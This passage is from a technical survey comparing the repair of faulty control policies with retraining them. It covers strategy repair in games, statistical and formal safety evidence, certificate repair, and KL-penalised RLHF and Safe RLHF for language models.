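Gaillard, Patrizi and Perelli (2023), in *Strategy Repair in Reachability Games*, prove the same result by reduction from a different problem, vertex cover. Their game is the special case in which every road is two-way. Each road then forms a loop between two junctions, and the car must leave the loop at one of them.

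The difficulty in both proofs comes from demanding the smallest change, and it also depends on what the strategy has to achieve. Suppose the only requirement is a hard safety constraint, and the owner wants the policy to be safe from every state in the largest feasible set, $X^*$. The policy is safe exactly when its action in each of these states is certain to keep the system inside $X^*$, so the smallest repair changes exactly the actions that could lead out of it. On a finite map, finding this repair takes no search, because each action can be judged separately. That isn't possible in the example with the loops, where driving on is harmless at any one junction and the strategy fails only because the car does it at all of them.

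The problem becomes hard again if the policy has to be safe only from certain starting states. Suppose each trip begins at one of 100 depots, and the exit the policy now takes from each depot is unsafe. The other exits lead to junctions where the policy's action is also unsafe, but a safe one is available. All 100 depots need a new action, but correcting one junction can give many depots a safe route. Finding the fewest junctions to correct is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard.

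### Other ways of counting changes

The difficulty of computing a repair also depends on how changes are counted. If the owner counts a changed action every time the car uses it and wants to minimize the count on the worst trip, the problem is a shortest-path game, in which one player tries to reach a goal with the lowest total weight. Such games can be solved in polynomial time if no weight is negative. Counting each altered state only once is harder, because the value of a change then depends on which other changes the repair already includes.

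*Counterfactual Causality* also measures the distance between two strategies as the largest number of altered states that any single trip meets under either one. If the old strategy never lets the car go in a circle, the closest winning strategy by this measure can be found in polynomial time. In general, it is NP-complete even to decide whether two given strategies are at least a certain distance apart.

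*Optimal Repair For Omega-regular Properties* (Dave, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) assigns a penalty to each change a repair makes to a system's output. Its example is a 3D printer whose motor sounds reveal whether it is printing squares or triangles. The owner wants an eavesdropper to keep hearing both shapes, and can disguise the sounds with extra motor movements that use three units of power each. Adding a fake square after every triangle uses three units per triangle. Adding one after every third triangle also meets the requirement and uses an average of one unit per triangle. The paper analyses such repairs as two-player games. If a repair is judged by its largest single penalty, polynomial-time algorithms solve the underlying games. If it is judged by an average or a discounted total, the games belong to a class that most theorists believe contains no NP-complete problem.

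### Searching for a small repair in practice

Gaillard and colleagues give an exact algorithm and a faster approximate one. Both start from the states where the current strategy wins, then search for frontier states, from which the car could move directly into this winning set but currently takes a different action.

The exact algorithm picks a frontier state and tries both changing the action there, which counts as one change, and keeping the action while looking for a repair elsewhere. It solves the rest of the problem for each option and keeps the result with fewer changes in total. Each choice can double the work, so the running time can grow exponentially.

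The approximate algorithm, called Greedy, picks the frontier state whose correction also makes the most other states safe, and always corrects it. It runs in polynomial time but can make more changes than necessary. In one example with six states, it makes three changes when two would be enough.

A test called MustFix helps both algorithms by checking whether the car could still win from a frontier state while keeping its old action there. If not, every winning strategy has to change that action, so the exact algorithm needn't try keeping it. On random games with 100 states, the test cut the exact algorithm's average time from 150 seconds to 7.6. The measured times show a speedup of 20 to 25 times on all but the smallest games, which is less than the two orders of magnitude described in the paper's text.

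In *Strategy Repair in Reachability Games via a Graph Quotientation*, Calamoneri, Gaillard and colleagues speed up the search by merging states. If correcting one frontier state would rescue a group of others that already lead to it, their method treats the group as one state. They prove that a smallest repair of the reduced game gives a smallest repair of the original. The table shows their average times and the share of Greedy's changes that were necessary.

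| Game | Exact, merged | Greedy, merged | Greedy, not merged | Necessary changes, merged | Necessary changes, not merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 2,000 states, few moves per state | 14.8 s | 14.8 s | 77.7 s | 100% | 100% |
| From vertex cover, 1,000 junctions, few roads | 11.2 s | 10.9 s | 86 s | 99.9% | 84.9% |
| From vertex cover, 70 junctions, many roads | 155 s | 0.12 s | 0.13 s | 86% | 74% |

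The exact algorithm was practical on the random games because MustFix settled almost every choice. On the vertex-cover games with many roads, its average time rose from 2.1 seconds at 50 junctions to 155 seconds at 70, and larger games exceeded the 15-minute limit. An owner willing to accept about 16% more changes than necessary could get an answer in an eighth of a second.

Times from different papers are much harder to compare. On random games with 700 states, Greedy took 60.85 seconds in the 2023 paper and 1.5 seconds in the later one, without merging. Both papers used the same model of processor and generated their games in nearly the same way, so most of the difference probably comes from better code.

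### Repairing a plan or making a new one

None of these times shows that repair is faster than starting again. Both algorithms of Gaillard and colleagues need the set of all states from which the car could win, so they must solve the whole game before they can finish a repair, and that solution would already have given a winning strategy.

Repair preserves more of the old strategy than solving the new game from scratch. Gaillard and colleagues found winning strategies for random games, replaced about a fifth of the goal states, and compared the two methods. With 700 states, repair changed an average of 96 actions and the new solution changed 257. They conclude that repair is "more convenient" when the goals change slightly, but they compared only the number of changes, not the time each method took.

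Researchers in automated planning faced the same question earlier, for plans that are fixed sequences of actions. Gaillard and colleagues credit Nebel and Koehler's 1995 study of plan reuse with showing that repairing a plan is not, in general, more efficient than making a new one. This is plausible, because an old plan may contain nothing useful, leaving the planner to do all the work. They also cite experiments by Gerevini and Serina in 2010 and Scala and Torasso in 2014 in which repair was more effective. Gerevini and Serina's method, like most others of that period, didn't guarantee the smallest change. These results therefore don't conflict with the hardness proofs, which apply to repair that must change as little as possible.

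Planners also had reasons to keep an old plan, such as preserving its good properties and making the result easier to check. The reasons for repairing a policy are similar. These benefits can justify a repair even when it takes longer to compute than a new plan.

### What carries over to neural policies

The hardness result applies most directly to controllers that store a separate action for each cell of the state space, like those that Kresse and colleagues repaired. A neural policy does not store its actions this way, so an algorithm that changes the action for one state at a time cannot work on it.

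Starting from scratch in a finite game takes little computation and is certain to succeed, whereas training a neural network can take millions of steps and still produce a poor policy. The claim that repair saves computation is therefore more plausible for neural policies than for finite games, but it needs measurements to support it.

Even small changes to a policy can take a lot of computation. In the minimal-deviation method of Zhou and colleagues, each round adjusts a set of safe trajectories to bring them closer to the original policy. This takes polynomial time if the safe states form a convex set, meaning that a straight line between any two safe states stays safe. Otherwise it can be NP-hard. A speed limit gives a convex set, but an obstacle does not, because passing it on the left or the right is safe while the average of the two paths hits it. Zhou and colleagues use an approximate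 solver, which replaces the constraint with a steep penalty and improves the trajectory step by step. It may return a path on the wrong side of the obstacle.

### Measured costs of repair and retraining

Repairing the roundabout policy took little simulated driving. Naive repair used five rounds of ten trips, and the minimal-deviation algorithm then ran for 25 rounds of at least ten trips each. The total was at least 300 trips, or about 125,000 steps and a little over an hour of simulated time. Each of Belouadah and colleagues' retraining runs took ten million steps, about 80 times as many. But those runs trained new networks on different tasks, while Zhou and colleagues corrected the policy's behavior on one stretch of road with the help of a model and a safety controller.

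Step counts also don't measure how much computation each step needs. Zhou and colleagues don't report how long their repair took, but their safety controller took 0.39 seconds on average to solve its problem. They say adjusting the trajectories takes about as long as ordinary predictive control, which solves a similar problem at every step. If each step of the last 250 trips required one 0.39-second solution, the adjustment alone took about 11 hours. If one step of retraining took a millisecond, ten million steps would take less than three hours. Under these assumptions, the repair would need far less experience than retraining but more computer time.

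Preparing a safety controller or model can also take more computation than training the policy, as it did for Oh and colleagues' fallback policy. A fair account of the computation needed for repair would include this preparation, unless the owner already had a suitable controller.

Majd and colleagues come closer to a direct comparison, because they started repair and retraining from the same policy. Repair needed far less robot time to reach the goal as often as retraining did, though the retrained policies were safer in the end. On a real robot, where an hour of data takes an hour to collect, this would save substantial time. Less robot time does not necessarily mean less processor time, since the repair still had to train a predictive model and solve an optimisation problem.

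The strongest evidence that repair saves time comes from Lv and colleagues, whose local repairs succeeded where retraining the policy and its safety proof for the whole state space ran out of time. Much of this advantage may come from having less to prove. Someone who relied on testing wouldn't need such a proof, so retraining could be much faster than it was here.

### When a repair pays for itself

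The corrected system also needs computing time for every decision it makes. Zhou and colleagues report that their neural network took 0.0003 seconds per decision, while the safety controller took 1,300 times as long. A repaired policy that never needs the controller avoids this delay.

The simulated car received a new command every 0.03 seconds, but the controller took 13 times that long to compute one. The simulation can be paused during the computation, but a real car at 8 m/s would travel about three metres while the controller computed a single command. On the same hardware, this filter could not run in real time, so the owner would need a faster solver or processor.

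Suppose the owner has such a processor but still pays for the same amount of computation. Let $C$ be the one-off cost of the repair in seconds of computing, and $q$ the share of decisions for which the old policy needed the controller. If the repaired policy never needs it, the repair pays for itself after

$$N=\frac{C}{0.39\,q}$$

decisions. The table gives $N$ for two assumed costs, with the equivalent driving time at one decision every 0.03 seconds. The 12-hour figure is close to the estimate for the roundabout repair.

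| Cost of repair | Controller needed every time | Once in 100 decisions | Once in 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 9,200 (5 minutes) | 920,000 (8 hours) | 9.2 million (77 hours) |
| 12 hours | 111,000 (55 minutes) | 11.1 million (92 hours) | 111 million (920 hours) |

The computation can be spread across a fleet. If 1,000 cars use the same policy, they make 111 million decisions in less than an hour of driving. The saving in computation may also be larger than the formula gives, because the controller must solve a second problem whenever it rejects an action and looks for a substitute.

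The table assumes that the owner keeps monitoring the repaired policy by simulating it several steps ahead before every decision. A simulation that covers the five seconds in the safety rule has 167 steps and takes about 0.05 seconds, even when nothing is wrong. An owner who removed the filter altogether would save this time on every decision. After about seven hours of driving, the time saved would equal the time spent on a 12-hour repair, even if the old policy had almost never needed the controller.

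At low intervention rates, most of the possible saving in computation therefore comes from switching off the monitoring. The owner needs strong evidence that the repaired policy is safe before doing that, and ten trips without an intervention are not enough. The 3,000 trips in the earlier example would be better evidence, but they add to the computation the repair requires.

### The missing comparison at equal compute

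None of these experiments compares repair with full retraining at equal compute. Zhou and colleagues didn't retrain a policy, Guan and Li retrained theirs only on failed scenarios, and Majd and colleagues counted robot time. The two lines of research are also largely separate. Calamoneri and colleagues write that there was no notion of policy repair before the 2023 paper on strategy repair, although Zhou and colleagues had defined the term in 2020.

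A fair test would start both methods from the same faulty policy and give them the same number of processor hours, including the hours spent on any safety controller, predictive model or verifier that a method needs. Retraining would need to cover the full range of scenarios. The test would measure return, repair rate and retention rate at several processor-hour budgets, because the ranking may change with the budget. Majd and colleagues' retrained policies, for example, improved greatly with longer training.

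The total computing time also depends on the number of faults. Suppose a repair takes 12 hours and full retraining takes 100. If the owner discovers faults one at a time and repairs each separately, nine repairs take 108 hours. Retraining would take less time if a single run could remove all nine faults, but it can do so only if the owner knows about them or the training scenarios happen to include them.

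## What the guarantee covers, and how long it lasts

Evidence that a repaired or retrained policy is safe can be strong or weak. Zhou and colleagues accepted a policy after ten trips without an intervention, while Kresse and colleagues produced controllers that a verifier could certify. The table ranks the main kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
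|---|---|---|
| No violation in sampled runs | The policy was safe in those runs | All other runs |
| Statistical bound | The violation rate is probably below a stated figure, for runs like those sampled | Rare failures, and conditions missing from the sample |
| Proof for stated regions | No violation from any starting state in those regions | All other starting states |
| Proof for all starting states | No violation from any permitted starting state | Errors in the model or in the safety property |

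These rows can differ widely. In Lu and colleagues' underwater-vehicle test, the verifier could certify only about an eighth of the regions where sampled runs had shown no failure.

The ranking also assumes that all the evidence concerns the same system, but a proof applies to a model of the car rather than to the car tested on the road. If the model has the wrong friction value, 1,000 trips on real ice without a violation are better evidence than a proof that covers every starting state.

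### What 1,000 clean runs show

Suppose a policy violates the constraint on a share $p$ of trips, and the trips are independent. The chance of $n$ clean trips in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

After 1,000 clean trips, the bound on the violation rate is 0.299%, or about one trip in 334. A policy with a higher violation rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing the test. The probability that this policy is below the bound isn't necessarily 95%, because it also depends on how likely a bad policy was before the test.

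Ten clean trips lower the bound only to 26%. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, calculates that it takes 299 clean trials to get the bound below 1%. A bound of one in a million would take about three million clean trips, or 10,000 hours of driving at 12 seconds a trip. Sampling therefore can't support a claim that failures are extremely rare unless the owner can run an enormous number of tests. Even 0.3% may be too high, because a fleet that makes 10,000 trips a day could then have 30 violations a day.

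If a failure occurs during the test, the owner needs a longer test to reach the same bound. *CORE-RL* (2026), which evaluates reinforcement-learning policies without looking inside them, needs about 45 episodes without a failure to show at 90% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%. With one failure, the same method needs 77 episodes.

The formula holds only if the trips are independent. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robots, warns that trials may be correlated because they share a set-up or an operator. Suppose the car makes its 1,000 trips over 20 days, 50 a day, and fails only in certain weather. If all the trips on one day share the same weather, the test is effectively a sample of 20 days. The 95% bound on the share of days with dangerous weather is then 13.9%.

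Repeated repair also weakens the guarantee, because each new test gives a policy that violates the constraints too often another chance to pass. Suppose an owner repairs a policy, tests it on 1,000 new trips, and tries a different repair if any trip fails. If each repaired policy has a true violation rate of 0.3%, each has about a 5% chance of passing. Over ten attempts, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (2023) addresses the related problem of choosing the best of several tested policies by requiring the bounds for all of them to hold at once. An owner who plans up to ten attempts can keep the overall confidence at 95% by requiring about 1,760 trips without a violation in each attempt, instead of 1,000.

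### When counterexample-guided repair ends with a proof

Counterexample-guided repair, which includes Boetius and Leue's safety-critic algorithm, can end with a proof that the policy is safe. If the verifier never misses a counterexample, the procedure stops only when the policy is safe from every starting state. A falsifier searches quickly but can miss counterexamples, so a repair that relies on one may stop while the policy is still unsafe.

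Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, prove that stopping also settles the question of quality. Each round looks for the best weights that satisfy the requirement at the known counterexamples, where "best" could mean the lowest training loss or the smallest change in the weights. If these weights turn out to satisfy the requirement everywhere, no other weights that do so can be better, because they were all available in the easier problem too. (If each round finds only a local optimum, the final result is also only a local optimum.)

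But the procedure may never stop. Boetius and colleagues work out what happens in several cases:

| Case | Does repair always stop? |
|---|---|
| Linear model, with inputs in a bounded region with flat sides | Yes |
| Single ReLU or sigmoid neuron, with inputs in a box | Yes |
| Neural network, bounded inputs | Unknown |
| Neural network, unbounded inputs | No |
| Verifier that returns any counterexample, not necessarily the worst | No, even for a linear model |

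In the first two cases, the verifier can always choose a worst violation at a corner of the input region. A repaired corner stays repaired in later rounds, so each round must find a new one. A box with five inputs has 32 corners, so repair stops after at most 32 counterexamples. In a larger network, the worst input can lie anywhere inside the box, and it can move whenever the weights change.

A small example from the paper shows why the choice of counterexample matters. The model has one parameter $\theta$ and must satisfy $\theta-x\ge0$ for every input $x$ between 0 and 1. The repair looks for the $\theta$ closest to zero that satisfies the constraint, so the answer is 1. A verifier that returns the worst counterexample gives $x=1$, and the repair finishes in one round. But a verifier that returns any counterexample could give 1/6, 1/4, 3/10 and so on, approaching 1/2. Each repair raises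 $\theta$ just enough to fix the latest input, so $\theta$ never gets past 1/2 and the repair never finishes.

This failure didn't appear in the experiments. Boetius and colleagues repaired several kinds of network, including aircraft-advisory networks and one that recognises handwritten digits. On these two kinds, stopping each search at the first counterexample usually saved time overall, although it often meant more rounds. For the digit network, starting with a falsifier and using the verifier only after the falsifier found no more counterexamples was faster still.

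All these networks produce single outputs, but a policy's safety depends on a whole trajectory. The proof for linear models extends to a linear controller in a linear system over a fixed number of steps, because every later state is then a linear function of the starting state. It doesn't extend to a neural driving policy. If there are finitely many starting states and each round of repair removes all the known counterexamples, the procedure will eventually finish, since no counterexample can come back. Otherwise the owner may have to stop it after a fixed time, with a policy that is safe on the known counterexamples but not proven safe in general.

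### Repairing the certificate as well as the policy

Repair can also include the barrier certificate, the kind of safety proof that Lv and colleagues refitted around new obstacles. Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024), in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, reverse the signs and use a function $B$ that must satisfy three conditions:

- $B$ is zero or positive at every starting state.
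- $B$ is negative at every unsafe state.
- Wherever $B$ is zero or positive, $dB/dt\ge -B$ as the system moves.

The last condition limits how fast $B$ can fall. After time $t$, $B$ is still at least $B(0)e^{-t}$, which is never negative, so the system can't reach an unsafe state.

Suppose a car must stay at least 5 metres from an obstacle at distance $d$, and let $B=d-5$. If the policy drives towards the obstacle at a speed of $0.5(d-5)$, then $B$ falls at a rate of half its value per second and the condition holds. At a speed of $2(d-5)$ the condition fails, although the car still slows down and never comes within 5 metres of the obstacle. So when the condition fails, the proof doesn't work, but the policy may still be safe.

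A certificate proves safety only if its conditions hold at every relevant state, and checking this requires a model of the system. Yu and colleagues assume that the owner has no model and can only run the policy. During these runs, their monitor flags unsafe states and states where the certificate's conditions fail. It estimates $dB/dt$ from the change in $B$ between consecutive observations. The method then trains the policy and the certificate together on the flagged states. A second monitor estimates how soon a violation could occur, so it can flag states before one happens.

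Yu and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks. In the first, a delivery drone had to reach its destination among 1,024 other drones. The safety rate is the share of time the drone spends outside the unsafe states, averaged over 50 flights.

| Drone policy | Safety rate | Time that the third condition holds |
|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 93.99% | 45.38% |
| Repaired from unsafe states only | 96.61% | n/a |
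| Repaired with the first certificate monitor | 99.13% | 90.66% |
| Repaired with the predictive monitor, three settings | 98.67% to 99.09% | 90.11% to 91.67% |

The first certificate monitor flagged fewer states than the simpler method (548 versus 878), but the repair based on it removed much more of the unsafe time. A likely reason is that the certificate can flag a state before a collision, when a different action would still help.

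The safety rate can make the result look better than it is. A flight lasts 120 seconds, so a rate of 99.13% still leaves about one second of unsafe time per flight. The rate also doesn't show how many flights avoided collisions entirely, as a hard constraint requires. Because the third condition still fails about 9% of the time, the repaired certificate doesn't prove that the policy is safe. Yu and colleagues state that their method doesn't guarantee correctness, and recommend it for policies with a safety rate of at least 90% before repair.

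In the second task, a ship had to travel along a river among 32 other ships. Its policy already had a safety rate close to 100%, so the repair changed only the certificate and left the policy fixed. After two rounds, which used 15,000 and then 20,000 more runs, the certificate's conditions failed much less often. An owner could use this kind of repair to look for better evidence about a policy without changing how it behaves.

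### Staying safe through later training

A test or proof applies to the weights the policy had when it was tested or verified. If the owner later trains the policy for a new task, the earlier evidence may no longer apply. *SafeAdapt* finds a region of weights in which every policy is safe on the old task, then keeps all later training inside that region.

The method starts from a list of actions that could lead to an unsafe state at the next step. It considers only the states in which at least one action is on the list, and assumes that the policy always takes its most probable action. Suppose a state has $M$ safe actions and the policy gives them a total probability greater than

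$$\frac{M}{M+1}.$$

At least one safe action must then have a probability above $1/(M+1)$, while all the unsafe actions together have less than that, so the policy will take a safe action. With three safe actions, their combined probability has to be above 75%.

Next, the method allows each weight to vary within an interval around its current value. It computes a lower bound on the total probability of safe actions that holds for every combination of weights in these intervals, and makes the intervals as large as it can while keeping the bound above the threshold. If later training moves a weight outside its interval, the method resets it to the nearest endpoint. For example, if a weight of 0.8 may vary by 0.05 and an update raises it to 0.9, the method sets it to 0.85.

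The guarantee requires a finite set of states and actions, at least one safe action in every state considered, and a policy that already passes the probability test. An owner with a faulty policy therefore has to repair it first. The list of unsafe actions also covers only the next step, so the owner would have to add any action that makes a later crash unavoidable. *SafeAdapt* suggests that future work derive the list from a shield, which could cover requirements that span several steps.

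One test used Frozen Lake, a small grid where the policy must reach a goal without falling into holes. The policy learned one map and then trained on another with the holes in different places. The comparison included EWC, which penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for the old task. The results are averages over ten training runs.

| Training on the new map | Old map, safe choice in risky states | Old map, safe trips | Old map, reward | New map, reward |
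|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 88% | 10% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| EWC | 94% | 60% | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.90 | 1.00 |

After fine-tuning, the policy still chose a safe action in 88% of the risky states but completed only 10% of its trips safely, presumably because the states where it chose wrongly were on its usual path. In the other test, where the policy had to collect good apples and avoid poisoned ones, all three methods kept every trip on the old task safe. The policies trained with fine-tuning and EWC still chose unsafe actions in 7% of the risky states, but their trips didn't pass through those states.

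These results show that a hard limit on the weights can work where a penalty fails, though only on very small problems. On larger Frozen Lake maps, up to eight squares by eight, *SafeAdapt* kept the policy safe on the old task, but performance on the new one dropped slightly. The guarantee doesn't cover safety on the new task, and the permitted region may not contain a good policy for that task.

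### Constraints that change with the environment

A policy that doesn't change can still become unsafe when conditions do. A following distance that is safe on a dry road may be too short on a wet one, so a policy can obey its constraint and still crash. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) presents LILAC+, a method that keeps the general goal, such as avoiding collisions, but adjusts the detailed limits as conditions change.

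LILAC+ estimates the current conditions and predicts the next ones. It then adjusts the constraints in three ways:

- It changes limits such as the minimum gap to the car ahead to suit the current and predicted conditions.
- It tightens the limits if conditions seem likely to change faster than the policy can adapt.
- It divides the remaining safety budget among the remaining steps, to limit the cost of each action.

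The limit on the cost of the next action is

$$\tau=\frac{B}{N}\cdot\frac{1}{1+\alpha R+\beta\max(0,\rho-1)},$$

leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero. Here $B$ is the remaining budget, $N$ the number of remaining steps and $R$ the predicted risk. The ratio $\rho$ compares the predicted speed of change with the speed the policy can handle, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how strongly the limit responds. With a budget of 10 for 100 steps, the basic limit is 0.1 per step. If $R=1$, $\rho=2$ and both settings are 1, the limit falls to 0.033.

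The constraints shape the policy's training and act as a filter while it runs. In the main test, a simulated car merged onto a motorway while traffic density, other drivers' aggressiveness and sensor noise changed.

| Method | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 165.10 | 177.56 |
| Fixed constraints | 4.76 | 119.48 |
| Adaptive constraints | 1.55 | 109.70 |

Fixed constraints achieved most of the improvement. Adapting them removed two-thirds of the remaining violations and lowered the reward by a further 8%. The adaptive version kept slightly less clearance than the fixed one, so the drop in violations didn't come simply from keeping the car farther from other traffic at all times.

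The test was easier than real driving because LILAC+ read the traffic conditions directly from the simulator, whereas a real car would have to infer them from its sensors. Tomashevskiy lists conditions that would void the method's guarantee, including inaccurate predictions, sudden changes of an unfamiliar kind and the lack of any safe action. All three could occur when a car on a dry road reaches the first patch of ice.

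### Model errors, unfamiliar states and new constraints

None of these experiments tests repair, retraining and filtering under the same set of changes, but their methods and assumptions suggest how each would perform.

| Change | Repair | Retraining | Filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the environment model | A correction or proof based on the model may fail | The policy may fail where the simulator was wrong | The filter may intervene too late |
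| State outside the tested region | A local repair usually leaves the old action in place | The new policy may act differently from the old one | The filter can check the action if its model covers the state |
| New constraint | Repair again, keeping the old requirements | Train and test again | Recompute the filter |

A filter has the clearest advantage when the constraint changes, because the owner can often recompute the filter without changing the policy, as with Anand and colleagues' shields. Local repair ranks second, since some of the old evidence still applies, and full retraining ranks last.

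Filters can also do well in unfamiliar states. Suppose the owner has tested the car on ice at up to 20 m/s, and a downhill stretch brings it to 25 m/s before the road levels out. Braking at 1 m/s², it needs 312.5 metres to stop. A filter that uses the equations of motion can calculate this even if no one has tested that speed, and start braking with 350 metres left. A repaired or retrained policy might also brake in time, but the tests at lower speeds don't show that it will. A filter that relies on a trained network to recognise safe states has the same weakness as the policy.

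An error in the model is a problem for all three. In the earlier example, a filter that assumed a braking rate of 1 m/s² when the real one was 0.9 let the car hit an obstacle. If the filter had assumed 0.8, it would have started braking at 62.5 metres, and the car would have stopped about 7 metres short. The owner can build the same margin into a repair, or train the new policy on a range of friction values. In each case, the guarantee covers only errors within the assumed margin. Yu and colleagues use a method that doesn't need a model, but it provides no proof.

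Adding a filter to the repaired policy can help cover these weaknesses, but it helps less if both depend on the same model. Suppose the repaired policy would violate the constraint on 1% of trips, and the filter would fail to prevent a violation on 2%. If the failures were independent, they would coincide on 0.02% of trips, or one in 5,000. *R-BED* warns against assuming independence without evidence and gives the smaller of the two rates as the upper limit. Here that limit is 1%, which would be reached if the filter also misjudged the ice on every trip where the policy failed.

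## The same choice for language models

A language model is also a policy. Its state is the text so far, which includes the user's prompt and everything the model has written in reply. Its action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The model gives every possible token a probability, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the longer text is the next state. A complete answer is a trajectory. If the model can run commands or browse the web, the results enter the text, so the next state also depends on the outside world.

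Developers build such a model in two stages. Pretraining teaches it to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, which produces a base model. Post-training then shapes how it answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company first fine-tunes the base model on good sample answers and then applies reinforcement learning with several reward signals.

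Pretraining a large model can occupy thousands of processors for months, so starting again from random weights is a last resort. The safety property is also rarely defined formally. Nobody can list all the answers that count as flattery in the way an engineer can define the edge of a lane in metres. Developers therefore rely on human raters or a second language model to judge each answer, and any error in that judgement becomes an error in the constraint.

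No verifier covers all prompts either. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500}$ possible prompts of 100 tokens. The aircraft network that Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired had only five inputs, yet they could prove the repair only on flat slices of the input space. The evidence about a language model therefore comes almost entirely from samples, and 1,000 clean answers are compatible with a failure rate of 0.3%. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week. If each of them sent one prompt a week, a 0.3% failure rate would produce 1.5 million bad answers a week.

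### How far back to go

A developer who finds a fault after release can undo more or less of the training.

| Option | What it replaces | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Roll back the release | Everything added since an earlier version | An earlier version without the fault |
| Small corrective fine-tune | Some behaviour of the current model | A few hundred or thousand examples, and tests for side effects |
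| Repeat post-training | Everything learned since pretraining | The base model, the post-training data and better reward signals |
| Pretrain again on filtered data | The whole model | The text collection, a way to filter it, and far more computation |

The corrective fine-tune is the closest to repair, and the last two options are forms of retraining. Rolling back needs no training, but it discards any improvements in the newer version and can't fix a fault that every earlier version shares.

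A developer can also leave the weights unchanged and correct the model while it runs, by changing its standing instructions (the system prompt), filtering its answers or restricting its tools. A company that only rents access to someone else's model often has only these options.

### The KL penalty as a minimal-deviation term

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a reward model $r(x,y)$ to predict how much they would like answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The language model then learns to maximise

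$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big),$$

averaged over prompts. Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference model, usually the one that supervised fine-tuning produced, and $D$ is the same KL divergence that measured the size of a repair. The number $\beta$ sets how much reward a given change must bring to be worthwhile. The penalty also protects against errors in the reward model, which is least reliable on answers unlike those that people compared.

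For a single prompt, the best policy has an exact formula:

$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

To see why, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

Substituting this into the objective gives $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta D(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is never positive and is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$.

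The penalty therefore makes $\pi^*$ the closest policy to the reference among all those that earn at least as much reward. If another of these policies had a smaller divergence from the reference, it would score higher on the objective, which is impossible because $\pi^*$ maximizes it.

Suppose the reward is 0 for a safe answer and $-k$ for an unsafe one, and the reference model answers unsafely with probability $p$. The formula reduces this probability to

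$$\frac{p\,e^{-k/\beta}}{1-p+p\,e^{-k/\beta}}$$

and leaves the relative probabilities of the safe answers unchanged. With $p=0.1$ and $k=1$, the new probability is 1.5% for $\beta=0.5$ and about five in a million for $\beta=0.1$. As $k$ grows, the result approaches the reference model conditioned on safe answers, which is the closest safe policy for a single decision. With any finite $k$, some unsafe answers remain possible, so the method can't enforce a hard constraint.

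Whether this training counts as repair depends on the reference. If $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the released model, the penalty discourages changes to the behaviour users already see. If it is an earlier checkpoint, the new model may differ from the released one in many ways.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the reward equation to train on comparisons between answers, without a separate reward model. $Z(x)$ is the same for any two answers to one prompt, so it cancels when DPO compares them. The reference model remains in the equation, so DPO still penalises deviation from that model.

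The formula also implies that training against harmful answers should not change how the model answers harmless prompts, because $\pi^*$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ on any prompt where every answer earns the same reward. But training only approximates the formula, and a real network shares its weights across all prompts, so its answers to harmless prompts may still change.

### A separate constraint on harm

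Ordinary RLHF combines helpfulness and harmlessness in one reward. Dai and colleagues separated them in 2023 with a method called Safe RLHF. Raters judge which answer is more helpful and, as a separate question, which is more harmful. The developer trains a reward model $r$ on the first set of judgements and a cost model $c$ on the second, with positive costs for harmful answers and negative costs for safe ones. The language model then maximises reward under the constraint

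$$\mathbb{E}\big[c(x,y)\big]\le 0.$$

This is a constrained Markov decision process, which Safe RLHF solves with an adaptive Lagrangian multiplier, so the developer no longer has to guess how many points of helpfulness should outweigh a harmful answer. For a fixed multiplier $\lambda$, the best policy has the same form as before, with $r-\lambda c$ in place of $r$.

But the constraint limits only the average cost, and negative costs can cancel positive ones. Suppose 95% of answers have a cost of −1 and 5% have a cost of 10. The average is $-0.95+0.5=-0.45$, so the model satisfies the constraint even though one answer in 20 is seriously harmful. A developer could bring the constraint closer to what most people mean by safety by setting a stricter limit or counting only the positive costs, but neither change would make it hold for every prompt.

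### What safety training has cost in capability

Researchers have long worried that safety training makes models less capable. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces the study of this "alignment tax" to a 2021 paper by Askell and colleagues. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), Lin and colleagues later found that RLHF made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and question answering. Model merging, which combines the weights of different models, worked best of the remedies they tried, but a slight loss remained.

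Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, found a much larger loss in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. They fine-tuned every weight of three such models, all built on the same 32-billion-parameter base model, with five passes over 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe answers. In one dataset, DirectRefusal, each answer contains a short, fixed thought and a refusal. The other, SafeChain, has long chains of thought.

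The table gives accuracy on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, followed by the share of 1,000 harmful prompts that got a harmful answer.

| | s1.1-32B | DeepSeek32B | LIMO32B |
|---|---|---|---|
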